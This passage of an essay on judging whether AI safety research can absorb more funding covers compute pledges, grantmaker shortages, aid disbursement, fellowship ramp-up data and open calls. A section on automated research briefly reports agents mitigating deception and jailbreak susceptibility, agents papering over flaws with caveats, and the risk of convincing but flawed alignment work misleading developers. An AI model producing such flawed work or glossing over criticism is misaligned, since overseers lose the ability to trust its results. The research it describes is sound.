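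In monitoring, she has to read the twelve proposals before she can call the direction misallocated. Suppose eight of them, costing $3 million in total, meet her standard. She could fund them now. But if the foundation would have funded them nine months later anyway, her money starts them nine months earlier and frees $3 million of the foundation's money. If the same backlog would then delay that money, she has gained little beyond the earlier start. She might do better to offer $100,000 for a specialist who could help the foundation clear its backlog within two months. The same eight projects would get started, and she would keep most of her $3 million.

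### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Companies sometimes pledge computing power instead of money. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

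According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, it is well below the roughly 4% the team would have received in ten months at 5% a year. But it would fit the third schedule, so the figure alone doesn't establish that OpenAI was behind on the pledge when it disbanded the team.

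Refused requests are more informative. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, and one said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team evidently had plans that needed more computing power than it got. Nobody has published enough to show whether those plans were better than the company's other uses for the same chips.

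Five sources said the trouble became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several also said the team lost its most influential advocate when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, stopped working with it after the dispute.

An outside funder who took the pledge at face value might have decided that research on controlling very capable systems had all the resources it needed. Before subtracting a pledge from what a direction needs, she should ask what the percentage is a percentage of, when the resources will arrive and who has the authority to release them. She can also ask the researchers which requests the company has refused.

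### Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers

According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected in May 2026 to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants that year. That is more than twice what Manifund estimated Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. At the 2025 average of roughly $1.8 million a grant, spending that much would take nearly 570 grants. Coefficient Giving was also advising dozens of other funders.

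Each unfilled grantmaker job delays $30 million or more a year, about 3% of the 2026 budget. That amount would be hard to notice in Coefficient Giving's overall payout figures, but it is ten times what the theory direction receives in a year.

A shortage of grantmakers' time probably hurts small research directions most. One commenter noted that a funder's legal risk and operating costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. A grantmaker with time for one more investigation can therefore direct far more money by renewing a $5 million grant than by assessing a $300,000 theory project, even if the theory project offers more value per dollar.

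Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing new projects and recruiting people to lead them. The post's author said he would rather have had enough staff to do both. Closing a call reduces the number of waiting applications without funding any research, so that number is a poor sign of demand afterward. Asking researchers what they would have submitted would be better.

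The author attributed the lack of good applications for many important gaps partly to understaffing, because grantmakers with more time can search for founders, but he acknowledged that suitable founders were also scarce. A commenter thought that Coefficient Giving had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, the commenter argued, new grantmakers would help only if recruiting founders worked, and he had seen no convincing evidence that it did. The author reported strong success so far but gave no figures. A funder could settle much of this for one direction by counting how many searches produced a founder and how many of those founders' projects later met the funding bar.

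The commenter who objected that five organisations could each use another $10 million meant Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems; the MATS fellowship; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. If so, a funder could place $50 million with very little searching. Another commenter replied that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at $10 million each.

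The funder could check with Coefficient Giving and the grantee which of the author's four reasons for a funding gap applies:

| Reason for the gap | What would confirm it |
| --- | --- |
| The grantee wants money from other funders | It has limited how much it will accept from Coefficient Giving |
| The extra work is good but below the bar | A grantmaker has estimated the value of the extra sum, not only of the organisation as a whole |
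| The grantee has only recently become able to use more | Its expansion plan is newer than its last review |
| It is waiting for an investigation | It has a place in the queue and no grantmaker assigned to it |

The author added that Coefficient Giving may have just approved a large grant that few people know about, in which case there is no gap left to fill. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving should tell another fund which reason applied to each applicant. Even a one-word answer would help an outside donor, who should be keen to fund a group stuck in the queue but much more careful with one whose plans fell below the bar.

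Another commenter doubted that grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, and 28 people per grantmaker did not seem like a heavy load to him. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding. Nobody knows that number, but the age of the proposals in the queue would be easier to measure and show more directly whether grantmakers are keeping up.

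### Slow payments at the Global Fund

International aid has better records of the later stages of funding. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which started in 2002, pays for health programmes in poorer countries. *The Global Fund's paradigm of oversight, monitoring, and results in Mozambique* gives the country's totals up to 2016: more than $972 million in signed grants, $802 million committed and $620 million paid out. The Fund had therefore paid out 77% of the committed money and 64% of the signed grants. The article attributes the differences to grants that were still running, so neither percentage is evidence that Mozambique was struggling to use the money.

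Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the Global Fund, looked for slow grants by comparing payments with each grant's age. Payments normally followed every three months, so it flagged any grant whose only payment was more than a year old. It also flagged two-year grants that had been signed more than a year earlier but had paid out less than 20% of their money, when an even schedule would have paid out about half. Either delay suggested that the recipient was having trouble carrying out its plan. Aidspan warned that both tests would miss many slow grants.

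The theory institute in the example above would pass them, because it received all its money at the start. To catch it, the funder would need a measure that the Global Fund also uses, actual spending divided by the grant's budget. For the institute this is 38%. Aidspan notes that people sometimes substitute payments when they have no spending figures, which for the institute would give 100%. (The Global Fund calls this measure absorptive capacity, but it only describes how much of an existing budget a recipient has used. A group could spend its whole budget and have no good use for another dollar.)

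A delay may have little to do with the recipient's core work. *Did the first Global Fund grant (2003–2006) contribute to malaria control* traces slow progress in Timor-Leste to poor coordination, weak monitoring and a lack of project managers. The Global Fund's rules allowed the country to bring in outside technical help, but it asked late. A research group with good scientists could have the same trouble if it has nobody to run payroll or negotiate a lease. Hiring one operations manager might then enable more research than another large grant would.

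Assumptions about who can absorb money can also be wrong. Between 2003 and 2005, low-income countries, and those whose health systems were weak for their level of income, tended to use their Global Fund grants at a higher rate than others did, though some critics had expected the poorest countries to have the most difficulty. Politically stable countries also did well. A young theory group with no administrative record might likewise spend a grant faster than an established laboratory.

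But fast payment doesn't guarantee good work. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2005 that the Global Fund had not documented why it paid some recipients who reported meeting few of their targets. The Global Fund also kept no record of the payment requests it refused. It was responding partly by strengthening its own staff and simplifying its procedures, so the Fund had to improve as well as the recipients.

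### How GiveWell's surplus became a shortage

People misread GiveWell's plan to carry about $110 million from 2021 into 2022, and the case is well documented. GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) explained that GiveWell could have spent the money immediately but expected to find much better uses later. In a longer set of answers, GiveWell (2021) said that its biggest obstacle was having too few researchers to find good opportunities, and that it did not think such opportunities were lacking.

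GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, could have used far more money, but GiveWell usually looked for programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021) quoted GiveDirectly's managing director, who complained that GiveWell undervalued what money could achieve today. The two organisations disagreed about how cost-effective a programme had to be to deserve funding, and the size of the unspent balance could not settle that.

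Eight months after making its November 2021 forecast for 2022, GiveWell expected to run short of money. The table compares that forecast with its position in July 2022, when GiveWell (2022) announced the change.

| | November 2021 forecast | July 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New money | about $760 million | $500–600 million |
| Carried over from 2021 | $110 million | about $20 million |
| Opportunities above the bar | $740 million | up to $750 million |
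| Difference | $130 million too much | $130–230 million too little |

(The first figure assumes that the $870 million GiveWell expected to have available included the $110 million carried over, which fits its other forecasts. The last row leaves out about $40 million that it had received by January 2022 but could not yet grant.)

GiveWell said it reversed course because it had found many more opportunities and because it expected less money after financial markets fell. The growth in opportunities was real. *Update on GiveWell's strategy* (Arjmand, 2022), a paper for GiveWell's board, reports that GiveWell found about $500 million of opportunities in 2021 and that its research staff grew from 22 to 29 in the year to February 2022. But some of the increase came from a lower bar, since most of the 2021 grants were at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers, while the $750 million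 included anything above six times.

GiveWell had also planned for this growth. It forecast $740 million of opportunities in November, and Arjmand gave $750 million as the target in March, so better research accounts for only about $10 million of the swing between the forecast and July. Open Philanthropy cut its tentative contribution from $500 million to $350 million, which accounts for another $150 million. Lower expectations for other donors account for between $10 million and $110 million, and the remaining $90 million or so is the difference between the planned and actual carry-over.

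More research had made a bigger difference the year before, in 2021, when GiveWell made finding $60 million of additional opportunities its top priority and found about $300 million. Arjmand partly credits the clear and urgent goal, which led staff to make larger first grants to programmes they would once have approached more cautiously. An outsider looking only at the surplus would have missed how quickly the supply of good opportunities was growing.

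According to GiveWell (2024), the carry-over was smaller than planned because it had treated about $18 million of donations as free to allocate although the donors had already chosen a charity, and had overlooked about $25 million that it had earmarked for existing programmes in case they needed it. The same mistake would be easy to make with research grants. For example, Coefficient Giving may pay Resolution a further $52 million, depending partly on hiring, so that money is neither spent nor available to another group.

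After planning to raise its bar to ten times the value of cash, GiveWell held money back again. GiveWell (2023) reports that it raised $603 million in 2022 and directed $439 million, or 73%, down from 89% the year before. The share fell mainly because GiveWell expected less from Open Philanthropy in future, so it kept about $128 million of Open Philanthropy's 2022 contribution to pay for the best opportunities later. In 2023, GiveWell directed $216 million of the $355 million it raised, or 61%. The share it directed fell in both years, even though it had gone from a surplus of money to a shortage.

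GiveWell believes that announcing the $110 million reduced its donations. Because it expected so much money, it had also put more effort into hiring researchers than into fundraising, which widened the later funding gap. Many of its donors kept believing that it had more money than it could spend, and GiveWell found that belief hard to correct.

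## Measuring how fast newcomers become productive

GiveWell found more to fund partly by hiring more researchers. A research direction can grow the same way, but only as fast as newcomers learn to work without much help and then to supervise others. If that takes one year, the direction will soon have room for far more money than if it takes three.

### Three milestones

For each person who enters a direction, the funder should record the dates of three events:

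- the first useful result under supervision, such as an experiment that the mentor relies on in later work
- the first independent result, where the newcomer chose the question and someone outside the group thinks the answer was worth paying for
- the first successful supervision, when a person they supervise produces a useful result of their own

A funder should decide what counts as a useful result before looking at any newcomer's record. In theoretical research, a counterexample that makes a mentor abandon a conjecture is useful, even if nobody would publish it.

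The evaluator should measure time from when a person begins work in the direction, not from when they finish a fellowship. She should also note what they did before. A direction that recruits only people with doctorates will seem to train them quickly, although much of their training happened elsewhere.

A newcomer can reach the first milestone and still be far from the second. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Organisations said that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Many groups had too few senior people to supervise, so they hired only researchers who needed very little supervision. A newcomer who has passed only the first milestone would still take up these groups' scarce supervision time.

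### Following everyone who entered

Suppose ten people joined the theory direction three years ago. Four produced a first independent result, after 12, 14, 18 and 24 months. Three left after 6, 10 and 14 months, and the other three are still trying.

If the funder talks only to the four who succeeded, she will hear of an average ramp-up time of 17 months. At $200,000 a year, that suggests a cost of about $283,000 per independent researcher. But the ten people spent 206 months between them before succeeding, leaving or reaching today's date. That cost $3.4 million, or about $858,000 for each of the four, three times as much. (The cost per success will change if any of the remaining three succeed.)

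The fairest summary is that 40% of entrants reached independence within three years. Excluding people who left would raise the figure to 57%, and by that method the figure could be 100% for a direction that drove away everyone who struggled. The funder should still find out where those people went, because someone who now does the same research at an AI company may be supervising others there.

Recent entrants cause the opposite problem, since even those who will eventually succeed have had little time to do so. In an opt-in survey of alumni that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, 77% of respondents from earlier cohorts (56 of 73) had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of those from the two newest cohorts (12 of 33). The newest fellows may be just as good, because they had barely finished the programme at the time. The funder should compare cohorts at the same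 age, for example by the share who had reached each milestone after 12 and 24 months.

### From ramp-up time to absorptive capacity

Take a direction with ten supervisors in year 1. Each takes two new entrants a year, and half of all entrants eventually become supervisors. The number of supervisors then follows a simple rule:

supervisors this year = supervisors last year + (2 × 0.5 × supervisors when this year's new supervisors entered)

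| | One-year ramp | Three-year ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors in year 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 20 |
| New entrants in year 4 | 160 | 40 |
| Cost of those entrants at $200,000 each | $32 million | $8 million |

The direction doubles every year if the ramp takes one year. With a three-year ramp, it does not grow until year 4 and eventually settles at about 47% growth a year. The last row counts only new entrants. In the slow direction, up to 40 people who entered in years 2 and 3 are still in training and need another $8 million, so total training costs differ by a factor of two. The slow direction also spends far more to produce each supervisor.

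These results depend on some generous assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and shows what the year 4 intake would cost.

| Change | One-year ramp | Three-year ramp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $32 million | $8 million |
| Only a quarter of entrants become supervisors | $13.5 million | $6 million |
| A tenth of existing supervisors leave each year | $27.4 million | $6.9 million |
| The share who become supervisors falls from 50% to 40% to 30% in successive cohorts | $23 million | $8 million |
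| Only 20 good people a year want to enter | $4 million | $4 million |

Dropout hurts the fast direction more because it removes people who would have trained later cohorts. Falling entrant quality has no effect on the slow direction by year 4, but only because its weaker cohorts have not yet started supervising. If good entrants are scarce, shortening the training period does not increase intake, so the funder should check whether there are enough good applicants before she pays to speed up training.

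The calculation also assumes that nobody is partway through training in year 1, which is rarely true. If four of the theory direction's twelve juniors are a year away from supervising, the direction will go from three supervisors to seven next year, however long those four took to train. The funder could learn this by asking the seniors which juniors they would trust to supervise a newcomer, and when.

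Training newcomers also takes supervisors away from their own research. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that time spent on an additional fellow would come out of the time they spend on their own projects. If each supervisor takes on two newcomers, the amount of good work in a direction may therefore fall for a year or more before it rises above its earlier level.

### What the MATS records show about ramp-up time

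No fellowship seems to have published the dates of all three milestones for a full cohort. MATS comes closest to having the data needed. Its main programme lasts 12 weeks, and according to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and mentorship. MATS expects fellows in the extension to work with high autonomy.

Someone who completes both parts has therefore had about nine to fifteen months of support. The programme expects independence after the first three, but this is not a measured ramp-up time, and the interviews suggest that three months is too early to tell. MATS looks for applicants with research experience, generally at postgraduate level, which means many fellows began learning to do research years before joining.

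MATS reports a placement rate of 80%, and LASR Labs, another research fellowship, reports 90%. Both rates can include people who run experiments under close direction, so they don't measure how many alumni work independently. MATS also said, when announcing an earlier round, that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded a start-up in the field. This figure may be better evidence of the later milestones, because founders usually have to choose their own questions and supervise staff. But none of these figures measures how long alumni took to become productive or how many would have entered the field anyway. The 63 people on the MATS waitlist for summer 2026 would make a useful comparison group, since mentors wanted many of them too.

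The 2025 alumni survey has more detail, but only 123 people answered it, and successful alumni were probably keener to reply. The unsigned analysis of the results is also inconsistent. In its table, at least 83% of respondents in every cohort are at an AI safety organisation, but the range given in the text is 50–80% or more. According to the text, alumni mostly credit MATS with connections and a stronger résumé. In the table, however, the most common answer is better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, against 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections. This second discrepancy matters because a programme that mainly certifies people can speed up hiring without shortening the time they need to learn.

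Mentors' forecasts are another possible source of evidence. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. In the later survey, seven of the ten respondents whose most recent cohort was that one or its follow-up group reported a paper at a top conference. Ten volunteers are too few to show whether the mentors were right. A funder could learn more by looking up the publication records of all 56 fellows.

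### Can a direction keep its standards as it grows?

The unsigned MATS analysis reports that mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, ending with the one before summer 2026. The programme hardly grew over that period (mentors rated 95, 76, 106 and 93 fellows), so we can't tell from the ratings whether a direction that doubled its intake every year would have to accept weaker people. Mentors may also rate fellows relative to each other, in which case the average would stay much the same even if everyone got better or worse.

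Mentor ratings are a crude measure of progress. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to MATS's mission. *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one overall factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in those scores, compared with 25% if the four were unrelated. Some fellows may be good at all four, but a mentor who likes a fellow may also raise all four scores. The funder therefore could not tell from a high score whether that fellow can work alone.

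Another page of the analysis, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, tests whether MATS could have predicted these ratings. It reports R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a statistical model accounts for:

| Fellows in the sample | R-squared | Corrected for the number of features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 67 | 0.34 | about 0.24 |
| 55 | 0.26 | about 0.12 |

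The last column applies a standard correction, which assumes the model used the five application features that the page lists for the first cohort and nine for the other two. In samples this small, random features would produce an R-squared of roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on average. *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares other features for the later two cohorts and gets an R-squared of 0.20 and 0.21 at best, before any such correction.

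These figures suggest that choosing more carefully among good applicants may not raise the share of entrants who succeed. MATS has ratings only for people it accepted, so applications could still help rule out weak candidates, even if they reveal little about the differences among those who pass. A direction may have to take some people whose prospects are unclear and accept that some of them will leave. The same uncertainty makes expansion less risky near the cut-off, because the next applicant may be about as promising as the last one accepted.

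Reviewers' scores for the research plans that fellows write during the programme are not a good substitute for mentors' ratings. According to *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between the two was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, where 1 would mean that both put the fellows in the same order. The correlation between plan scores and whether a fellow later published was between −0.03 and 0.08, though some of those fellows had had little time to publish. A funder who judged progress by research plans could easily pick different people from one who asked their mentors.

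Averages may also hide the few people who matter most. MATS thought it plausible that the best one to five fellows in its summer 2023 cohort accounted for most of the cohort's impact, and that it would take 3 to 12 months to tell. In a direction with three supervisors, one excellent entrant could increase supervision capacity by a third.

None of this evidence gives separate ramp-up times for theoretical and empirical work. A newcomer in monitoring can run an experiment in a day and see whether it worked, while a theorist may spend months on a proof before finding the flaw. Theory probably takes longer, at least to the second milestone, but the funder should measure this instead of assuming that ramp-up takes three years. She could start with the twelve theory juniors and everyone who has left the three seniors' groups in the past five years.

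### Buying research labour as compute

A research direction that can't find more trained researchers might still be able to spend money on computing to run AI agents, which don't need years of training. A group can run a hundred copies of a model on the day a grant arrives. People still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and how much agents can add depends on how hard that is.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied a case where checking is relatively easy. They worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train a small model out of it. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for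 about half an hour, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Models trained with the agents' best-scoring methods did better than the untrained model on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each, at $150 an hour, on an idea for mitigating one of seven alignment failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human ideas.

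Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Two of the three people who ran the study work at Anthropic or in its fellowship, and they were testing Anthropic's model.

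An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting graphics processors. Eight hours of one researcher's time costs more, at $1,200. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

At $960 a run, $1 million would pay the model fees for about 1,000 runs, but no small direction has close to 1,000 well-defined failures to work on. Each failure in the study needed three to five validated benchmarks for the agents to improve on, plus another to check the result. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. How much money this kind of research can use may come to depend on how quickly people can build good benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing benchmarks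 is often the hardest part of empirical research and, in terms of automation, is more like conceptual work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much less defined task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running the same Claude model, with six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for experiments. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles earlier data. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

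The agents handled all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They began with ideas much like the original authors', but gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small or badly designed tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiment.

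Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger grant would probably not have made either paper succeed. They had plenty of computing power but lacked the judgement to use it well, like a newcomer who can run experiments but cannot yet choose them. In terms of the milestones, the agents in Chen's study produced useful results once people had defined the task, but those in the Kirgis study failed to produce a useful result independently.

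Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. A second run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but stronger models could do better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a related test of newer models, including Claude Opus 5, in which researchers judge three anonymised AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. A funder should look for the latest results from such tests before deciding how much research an agent can do alone.

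The Chen result is most relevant to work with good automatic tests, such as reducing sycophancy or improving resistance to jailbreaks. It is also encouraging for the parts of monitoring where researchers can plant acts of sabotage and count how many a monitor catches. The Kirgis result is more relevant to a direction that is still working out which experiments would answer its question. Neither study tested mathematical theory. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so agents might help theorists with proofs long before the agents can decide what is worth proving.

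In conceptual work, unlimited agents could even make matters worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers might then trust an unsafe system. If only three theorists can spot such an error, the direction can use no more agent output than those three have time to read.

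Agents can also take up supervisors' time that would otherwise go to newcomers. In the slow direction above, suppose that every supervisor takes one entrant a year instead of two and uses the time saved to oversee $300,000 of agent experiments. The direction can then use $5 million instead of $4 million in year 1, but by year 4 it has 15 supervisors instead of 20 and can use $7.5 million instead of $8 million. Whether the extra work now is worth the loss later depends on how good the agents' results are and how soon the agents will need less supervision.

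AI tools may also change how long newcomers take to become productive. People in the MATS interviews said that senior engineers get more out of these tools than juniors, who often accept bad code that someone later has to rewrite. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. A newcomer with an agent might therefore produce a useful result within weeks but take as long as before, or longer, to become independent. The funder should record how much of the first result came from an agent, and ask the newcomer to explain why the experiment was the right one to run.

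## Testing with a small amount of money

All the signals so far show how researchers behave when they expect little money. If a funder finds no proposals, vacancies or waitlists in theoretical alignment research, the researchers may have stopped planning for money they don't expect. She has to offer them some to find out whether they could use it.

GiveWell saw charities respond to available funding in this way in 2021. It had recommended about $80 million to programmes run by its top charities and expected to find another $190 million of good opportunities in the same programmes that year. A board member asked whether GiveWell had missed these opportunities before, or whether the charities were willing to expand only now that it could credibly pay. In *Board Review Questions* (2021), GiveWell's staff answered that charities were largely bringing it expansion plans, or developing them with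 its help, because it would credibly fund them. The staff thought the charities might have come forward a year earlier if GiveWell had been able to pay then.

Some of this was not new work, because GiveWell was also replacing funders who had pulled out. GiveWell also thought that organisations grow into larger budgets over time. It said that one that ran on $1 million ten years ago might use $100 million today, but could not have made that jump in a year. An offer of money can therefore prompt groups to produce plans within months, but it takes longer to learn whether they can carry them out.

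### Four kinds of trial

The sums and periods below are my suggestions for a direction that spends $3 million a year.

| Trial | Cost and duration | Misallocated | Capacity-limited | Low-merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open call, to find projects nobody has written down | Up to $1.2 million; four months to a decision | Several new proposals above the bar, with people ready to start | Sound ideas that lack people or supervisors | Able applicants whose ideas fall below the bar |
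| Grant paid in stages, to see if a group can grow | $600,000; 18 months | The group hires on time and the added work clears the bar | It hires late, or its existing work suffers | It hires and supervises well, but the added work falls below the bar |
| Higher pay, to tell scarce people from low wages | $450,000; six months to recruit, two years of pay | Qualified outsiders fill the jobs and do good work | The jobs stay open | The jobs fill, but the work falls below the bar |
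| Founder search, to find missing organisations | $500,000; 18 months | A founder starts soon and recruits easily | Nobody suitable, or only people the direction cannot spare | Good candidates find no plan above the bar |

An open call costs less than the table suggests, because the funder pays only for proposals she would want to fund anyway. But she has to announce a sum large enough to be worth planning for, because she won't learn from a $50,000 offer whether a group could use $400,000.

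Suppose she asks for one-page outlines and pays $3,000 for each of the best 20 to be developed into a full proposal. Before reading the proposals, she writes down that she expects 40% to be fundable if theory is misallocated and 10% if it is capacity-limited. Each fundable proposal then multiplies the odds of misallocation by 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = ⅔. Six fundable proposals favour misallocation by 14 to 1, three favour a capacity limit by 15 to 1, and four or five change the odds little. She can therefore take six or more as evidence of misallocation, three or fewer as evidence of a capacity limit, and four or five as undecided.

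The funder should count only proposals that are new to her and name a supervisor with free time. A low count could also mean that the direction has little merit, so she needs the reviewers' reasons for each rejection as well as the count.

For the staged grant, she could give the three theory seniors $200,000 for one new researcher, and promise $400,000 for two more if the first nine months go well. (Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a similar form on a far larger scale.) She might set these conditions for the second payment:

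- the new researcher starts within four months
- the twelve existing juniors still get at least four and a half hours of supervision a week each
- the seniors spend as much time on their own research as before
- the newcomer has produced something that a senior relies on

Supervision hours matter because the group could hire on time and still be overstretched. If the seniors have 60 hours a week to supervise 12 juniors, each junior gets 5 hours. Adding one junior reduces that to 4.6 hours, and adding three reduces it to 4. At 18 months, someone outside the group should judge whether the added work met the standard. Spending the money should not count as meeting a condition.

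A pay trial works like the 30% rise in the hiring example. For $450,000, the funder could add $45,000 a year to the salaries of five unfilled jobs for two years. She might decide beforehand to treat three or more hires from outside the direction within six months as evidence that low pay was keeping the jobs unfilled, and one or none as evidence of some other cause. The groups also have to agree beforehand whether existing staff get the same rise.

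For a founder search, she could pay someone $150,000 to approach 30 people over six months, and keep $350,000 for the chosen founder's first year. A reasonable threshold would be three serious candidates, at least one with a plan that independent reviewers rate above the bar. She will learn more about the direction from the number of candidates than from how the chosen founder does, since that person might fail for personal reasons. She should also record why people decline. If someone can't leave their eight students, that is evidence that supervision is scarce. If someone has studied the problem and thinks it hopeless, that is evidence of low merit. Someone who declines because they want three years of guaranteed money is objecting only to her terms.

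Running all four trials would use up most of her $3 million. Monitoring already has good proposals waiting for funding, so an open call would add little there, but a staged grant would show whether the groups can grow. In theory research, none of the rejected proposals was good enough to fund, so she should start with the open call.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger open call. It launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and gave researchers six weeks to send a short expression of interest. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time it announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

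This is good evidence that many researchers will write down an alignment project if a credible funder offers to pay for it, but weaker evidence about how many new projects there were. The Institute allowed several applications from one person and accepted non-technical work. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also encouraged applications from people who had failed to win money from two of its earlier schemes, so some of the 800 were older proposals.

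The 60 awards are a better measure of supply, but they partly reflect the Institute's help. Each shortlisted team worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert from the Institute who advised on methods, risks and budget. Sponsors had no vote in the final decision, so that they would not favour their own teams. Nearly 60% of the shortlisted teams won a grant. A funder without such experts might have found fewer fundable projects among the same 800 outlines.

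If the £27 million was spread evenly, each project got £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for only 33. Without the new partners, the other 27 would have gone unfunded despite being good enough to fund. The same may be true of some of the 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing, but a funder would have to ask the Institute whether they fell below its standard or the money ran out. She can pick out the theory projects from the public list of awards, but she would also need to know which theory proposals were refused to draw any conclusion about that direction.

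The terms of the call also determined which kind of capacity it could reveal. The Institute invited people who were only beginning to explore alignment, according to *The Alignment Project*, a page on the UK government's grants website. But it did not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills they needed, and it warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered research in the field. The call could therefore attract trained researchers willing to turn to alignment, such as mathematicians and economists, but a theory group could not have used the funding to train supervisors.

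Groups that already had staff had another advantage. The Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general, and it preferred teams to start about two weeks after signing. One questioner pointed out that this left no time to recruit. The Institute replied that teams could build recruitment into their schedules and it would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone. It also normally paid monthly in arrears, so a small group without reserves would have to find the money for its first month's salaries elsewhere.

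These numbers don't measure the quality of the research. Projects that began in early 2026 and run for six to 24 months will finish between mid-2026 and early 2028. Until outside reviewers have judged the results, the 60 awards show only that the Institute's panels expected good work.

### What happened to the second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August a notice on its *The Alignment Project* page said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expected to run other academic grant schemes.

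A lack of money may be part of the explanation. In February the Institute described the £27 million as the total available, but it now says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round. If the first round used all the available money, the Institute would have needed new contributions for another.

The Institute also lost people. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to California and start a nonprofit. Several members of the team that had run the Alignment Project joined him at the nonprofit, Resolution. A second round with 100 shortlisted teams would need many hours from experts like them.

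Either change could have stopped the round, and so could something the Institute has not mentioned. I would not take the cancellation as a judgment of the applicants, since the Institute said in February that the scale and breadth of the applications made it optimistic. Its budget does not seem to be shrinking either. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the Institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear whether any of it will pay for outside alignment grants.

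### Open Philanthropy's benchmark call

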